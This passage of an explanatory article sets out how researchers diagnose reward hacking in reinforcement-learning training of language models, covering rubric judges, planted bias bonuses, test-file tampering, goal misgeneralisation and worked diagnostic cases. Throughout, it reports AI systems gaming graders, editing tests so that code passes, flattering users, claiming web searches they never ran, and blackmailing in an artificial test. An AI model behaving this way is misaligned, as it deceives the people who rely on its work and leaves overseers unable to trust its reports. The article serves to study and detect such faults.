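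| Grader that misapplies its instructions | The training reward rises but a stronger grader's score does not | Retrain with a more accurate grader and the same instructions | The two graders may share errors |
| Stated goal that leaves something out | Strong graders confirm the score, but people prefer earlier answers | Add what is missing and retrain | People and judges have biases of their own |
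| Reward for the final answer only | Right answers come with strange or false text | Reward the neglected text and retrain | The text may have changed by chance |
| Wrong goal learned from a correct reward | The policy does well until conditions change | Retrain in conditions that separate the two goals | An undiscovered loophole can look the same |
| Habit from fine-tuning | The behaviour appears before reinforcement learning | Change the fine-tuning data and repeat both stages | Removing the obvious examples may not remove the habit |

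### What each test can establish

Rescoring means giving saved responses to a second, stronger grader. Both graders should score the same responses, because prompt format, sampling settings and random seeds can change benchmark scores, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) points out. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this test during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the policy's responses to unfamiliar prompts, and the researchers record how far the training judge overrates them. They also track the reward on the training tasks, since the gap could shrink just because training has slowed. The stronger judge can still be wrong. Experiments with gold reward models avoid this problem only by defining the gold model's preferences as the goal.

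For code, a developer can first rerun the policy's program on a clean copy of the original tests. If the program fails, the reward came from tampering. If it passes, the developer can try hidden tests, which were never shown to the policy or used to reward it. A program that fails only the hidden tests has probably benefited from gaps in the original ones. But the hidden tests may also be faulty, as some were in Zhang's experiment with small coding models. They must also cover cases where a shortcut fails. For example, a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is right about 2028 and 2032 but wrong about 1900.

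Repairing the environment and retraining, as in the LeetCode experiment, gives stronger evidence than any check on saved responses. Repairing the environment only when testing a finished model shows much less, because it stops the model from using the trick but doesn't reveal where the model learned it.

Comparing rewards for different responses to the same task shows which features the grader favours, and OpenAI used this method to trace the goblins. Comparing responses across tasks can be misleading. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the policy succeeds on 90 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones. It makes a joke in half its responses to easy tasks and a tenth of its responses to hard ones, and the jokes never affect the reward. Responses with jokes will still earn an average reward of 0.78, compared with 0.45 for the others, because most of them answer easy tasks.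 GRPO compares rollouts only within the same prompt, so it would not reinforce the jokes. Even within one task, a feature may accompany whatever earned the reward. A stricter test is to rewrite a response so that only that feature changes, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for flattery and jargon.

Finally, experts can check a random sample of rewarded responses by hand to find out whether they are correct, which the training record does not show. The sample has to be fairly large. In an earlier example, the reward rose while correctness fell by 6.5 points. Auditing 200 accepted responses from before training and 200 from after would measure that fall with a margin of error of about 5 points, which is barely enough to show that it happened. Even if an audit of 100 responses finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3 per cent. Auditors also need more than the few minutes per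 answer that evaluators had in Wen and colleagues' study.

### A misapplied rubric and an incomplete one

For questions with no single right answer, such as requests for medical advice, developers often reward the policy according to a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. A judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. A policy can exploit a judge that misapplies the rubric, or a rubric that leaves out something important.

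Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated these two faults in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, running the training twice for each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the same responses with the same rubrics, so any difference between the panel's scores and the training judge's came from how they applied the rubrics.

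The team compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40 per cent.

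| Subject and training judge | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The increases are better evidence of gaming than the levels, because if a judge's verdict on a criterion varies at random, its mistakes will keep appearing as new credits even when the policy has learned nothing. However, the measure misses any error that even one panel member shares with the training judge. Shared errors are a concern because GPT-5.4 and both training judges come from OpenAI.

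Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge was still improving at the end of training. Only the judge differed between the runs, so the weaker judge is the most likely cause of the decline, although the team trained only one policy per condition.

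The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In 36 per cent of the 53,447 cases, the response met only some of the criterion's requirements. In 34.6 per cent, the judge credited something that the response had not stated. In the rest, the judge accepted a related but different claim or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

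The team also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those responses without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. The training reward kept rising until the end of training or very close to it, so it gave no such warning.

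To look for gaps in the rubric, the team asked the panel to compare responses from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. For the medical policy trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's responses on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

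The rubrics help explain this result. About 90 per cent of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. A policy can therefore score higher by adding material, even if some of it is wrong or irrelevant. A simple length bias is unlikely to explain the panel's preference, because model judges tend to favour long answers and here they preferred the shorter ones. The warning sign based on the policy's own probabilities cannot detect this fault, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric.

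The evidence is stronger for the judge's errors as a cause than for the gaps in the rubric. The team changed the judge and retrained the policy, but did not retrain it with a more complete rubric. The team describes the link between the rubric's weights and the longer, less accurate answers as a correlation.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, changed the stated goal in a task where the grader made no errors. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A correct explanation names enough facts to settle the decision and no unnecessary ones, and a program can compute every correct explanation exactly. The first version of the reward gave half its weight to including the relevant facts and about a third to leaving out the rest. Within 25 steps, the average reward had risen slightly, but the share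 of exactly correct explanations had fallen from 58 to 33 per cent. The model's answers now included an average of two unnecessary facts, up from 0.5.

The team then changed the weights so that a padded answer always earned less than a correct one. In one run, padding no longer increased over time, but accuracy on new requests rose only slightly, from 53 per cent before training to 56 per cent. In another, accuracy fell to 6 per cent. The reward fell as well, so this was a training failure rather than gaming. The first reward clearly favoured padding, but two runs with such different results can't show that the new one reliably prevents it.

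### Planting a known bias

Researchers can also reverse the basic method by adding a fault to a working set-up and observing the effect. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with rubric scores from a language-model judge plus a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature. The feature was a particular word, a phrase of blessing, praise for the response itself, or a particular format. They tried each bonus on both general instructions and medical questions. Because they recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, they could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

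Gaming emerged in six of the eight runs, at very different times. The team compared these times with an odds ratio calculated from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
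| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular word | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medicine | Particular word | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

Features that accompanied good responses tended to spread sooner. The team suggests that training reinforced them along with the good responses. This overlap makes early gaming hard to diagnose, because the feature becomes more common as the responses really improve. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in how common each feature was at the start. The team thinks no gaming appeared in two of the runs because the feature was rare.

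The planted bonuses also did measurable harm. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. This kind of damage could fail to show up on general benchmarks. After training on instructions, the model rewarded for self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5.

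The team then built an agent that searches training logs for when gaming began. It saw the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The better of its two versions found the gaming in all six runs and was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because it dated the format trick 82 steps too late. Two simpler monitors, which checked training steps separately, each missed the gaming in three of the six runs. The comparison included only runs with gaming, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

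### Measuring what makes a trait spread

Planting a bias tests only causes researchers have already thought of. In ordinary training, a trait can spread because the grader rewards it, because it accompanies something else the grader rewards, or because updates that reinforce other behaviour happen to make it more likely. For example, bullet points became more common in the moral-dilemma experiment even though their association with reward was slightly negative.

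Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal way of measuring such pressures. The method is meant to explain a change in how often a model shows a trait by identifying and quantifying the training pressures behind it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the method on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. Apollo Research presents such measurements as a shared basis for comparing and testing the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread. It considers finding the pressures behind misaligned traits crucial to developing interventions that address the root cause.

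A simple example, not part of Apollo's framework, shows why it helps to separate the pressures. Suppose half of a policy's research reports are long, and a judge scores reports only on length, giving long ones 0.8 and short ones 0.4. The policy invents a search in 30 per cent of long reports and 10 per cent of short ones. Reports with an invented search then earn 0.70 on average, compared with 0.575 for the rest, so the judge seems to reward invention. But among reports of the same length, inventing a search does not change the score. The root cause is the bonus for length, because training that makes every report long and changes nothing else raises the share with invented searches from 20 to 30 per cent.

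A trait can become more common during training because it makes answers better, so measuring the pressure that favours it does not show whether it is a mistake. Developers still have to decide whether they want the trait. Explaining a trait in a released model would require data from its training, which companies rarely publish.

### Where the scheme breaks down

It is useful to separate faults in the environment, the grader and the stated goal, but these categories can overlap. An editable test file, for example, is part of both the environment and the grader. A practical way to locate the fault is to run the program against an untouched copy of the original tests. If the copy rejects the program, the fault is the policy's access to the file. If the copy accepts a wrong program, the tests are too weak.

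Sometimes either of two repairs would work. In the LeetCode experiment, for example, closing the loophole worked, and so did penalising its use. In such cases, it makes little sense to ask whether the opportunity or the reward was the real cause, but developers can still ask which is easier to remove.

A language-model judge works as a verifier when it compares an answer with a reference, but more like a reward model when it rates the quality of a story. A rubric can ask it to do both for the same response. Lambert's division between RLHF and RLVR is therefore less useful for diagnosis than finding out whether the grader misapplied its instructions or the instructions were incomplete, for example because they rewarded only the final answer.

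The survey by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, sorts gaming by what the policy exploits: surface features (as in flattery), shortcuts to the rewarded outcome (invented reasoning), the evaluator (manipulating a judge) or the environment (editing tests). These categories describe the behaviour well but do not always show what to fix, since flattery can come from a reward model's error or from real human preferences. Wang and colleagues also suggest that policies move from exploiting surface features to tampering as they become more capable. This may be a general tendency, but it does not always hold, because models with only 3 or 4 billion parameters learned to tamper with their tests.

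A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is always correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in the platform game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end anyway. Collecting the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one mattered. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks, tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that conspicuous features strongly influenced which goals carried over.

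Goal misgeneralisation does not fit the three-part scheme well. In the coin example, the grader was correct and the environment had no loophole, though placing the coin at random during training would have separated the two goals. Reward-seeking is also hard to place in the scheme, because it too can develop under a flawless grader. The test for it is to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader and compare their behaviour.

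Other habits come from fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, examined a version of Google's Gemini that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. It was often confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in an artificial test. They traced both traits largely to the model that had written the fine-tuning examples. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with another model's removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Developers should therefore check whether an odd behaviour predates reinforcement learning before they blame the reward for it.

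### Diagnosing three cases

If a coding agent edits a test file during training and earns full reward, but its program fails an unedited copy of the tests, the likely cause is that the environment let the policy change its own scoring. We can have high confidence in this diagnosis because researchers have repeatedly produced this behaviour in environments with such a loophole and, in the LeetCode experiment, removed it by closing the loophole. Someone should still read the original test, in case it was wrong and the agent corrected it.

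It is much harder to tell why a finished model edits a test file. It may have learned to do this from a loophole in training, from a few cheating examples in its fine-tuning data, or from both, as in *Countdown-Code*. Any particular explanation deserves low confidence unless the training data is available.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poor business plan is brilliant. This one answer reveals almost nothing about the cause, because the model may have flattered people before reinforcement learning. A developer with saved checkpoints can measure whether flattery increased during training and whether the grader scored flattering answers higher than honest answers to the same prompts. The developer can then ask people to compare those answers. If people prefer the honest ones, the grader's scores don't match their preferences. If people prefer the flattering ones, the grader has learned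 their preferences correctly, and the stated goal needs to include honesty as well as approval.

A diagnosis based on all these checks would deserve moderate confidence, and retraining without the suspected reward could raise that confidence to high. The reward based on thumbs-up clicks is reasonably likely to have contributed to the GPT-4o update's sycophancy. It is much less certain to have been the main cause, because the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic.

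Finally, suppose a model says that it searched the web, but the tool's log contains no search. The claim is almost certainly false, but the log doesn't show why the model made it. A judge may have mistaken invented searches for real ones, the reward may have ignored the claim, or the model may have been imitating how a person would describe the work. Without training data, any of these explanations deserves low confidence, and this is still true of explanations for o3's invented actions.

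With that data, the developer could count invented searches before and after reinforcement learning, and compare the rewards given to reports with real searches and reports with invented ones on the same task. If invented searches became more common and earned more, the leading explanation would be that the judge accepted them. The developer could then retrain the same starting model with a judge that checks the tool's log. If invented searches stayed rare in that run, the developer could be highly confident in the diagnosis.
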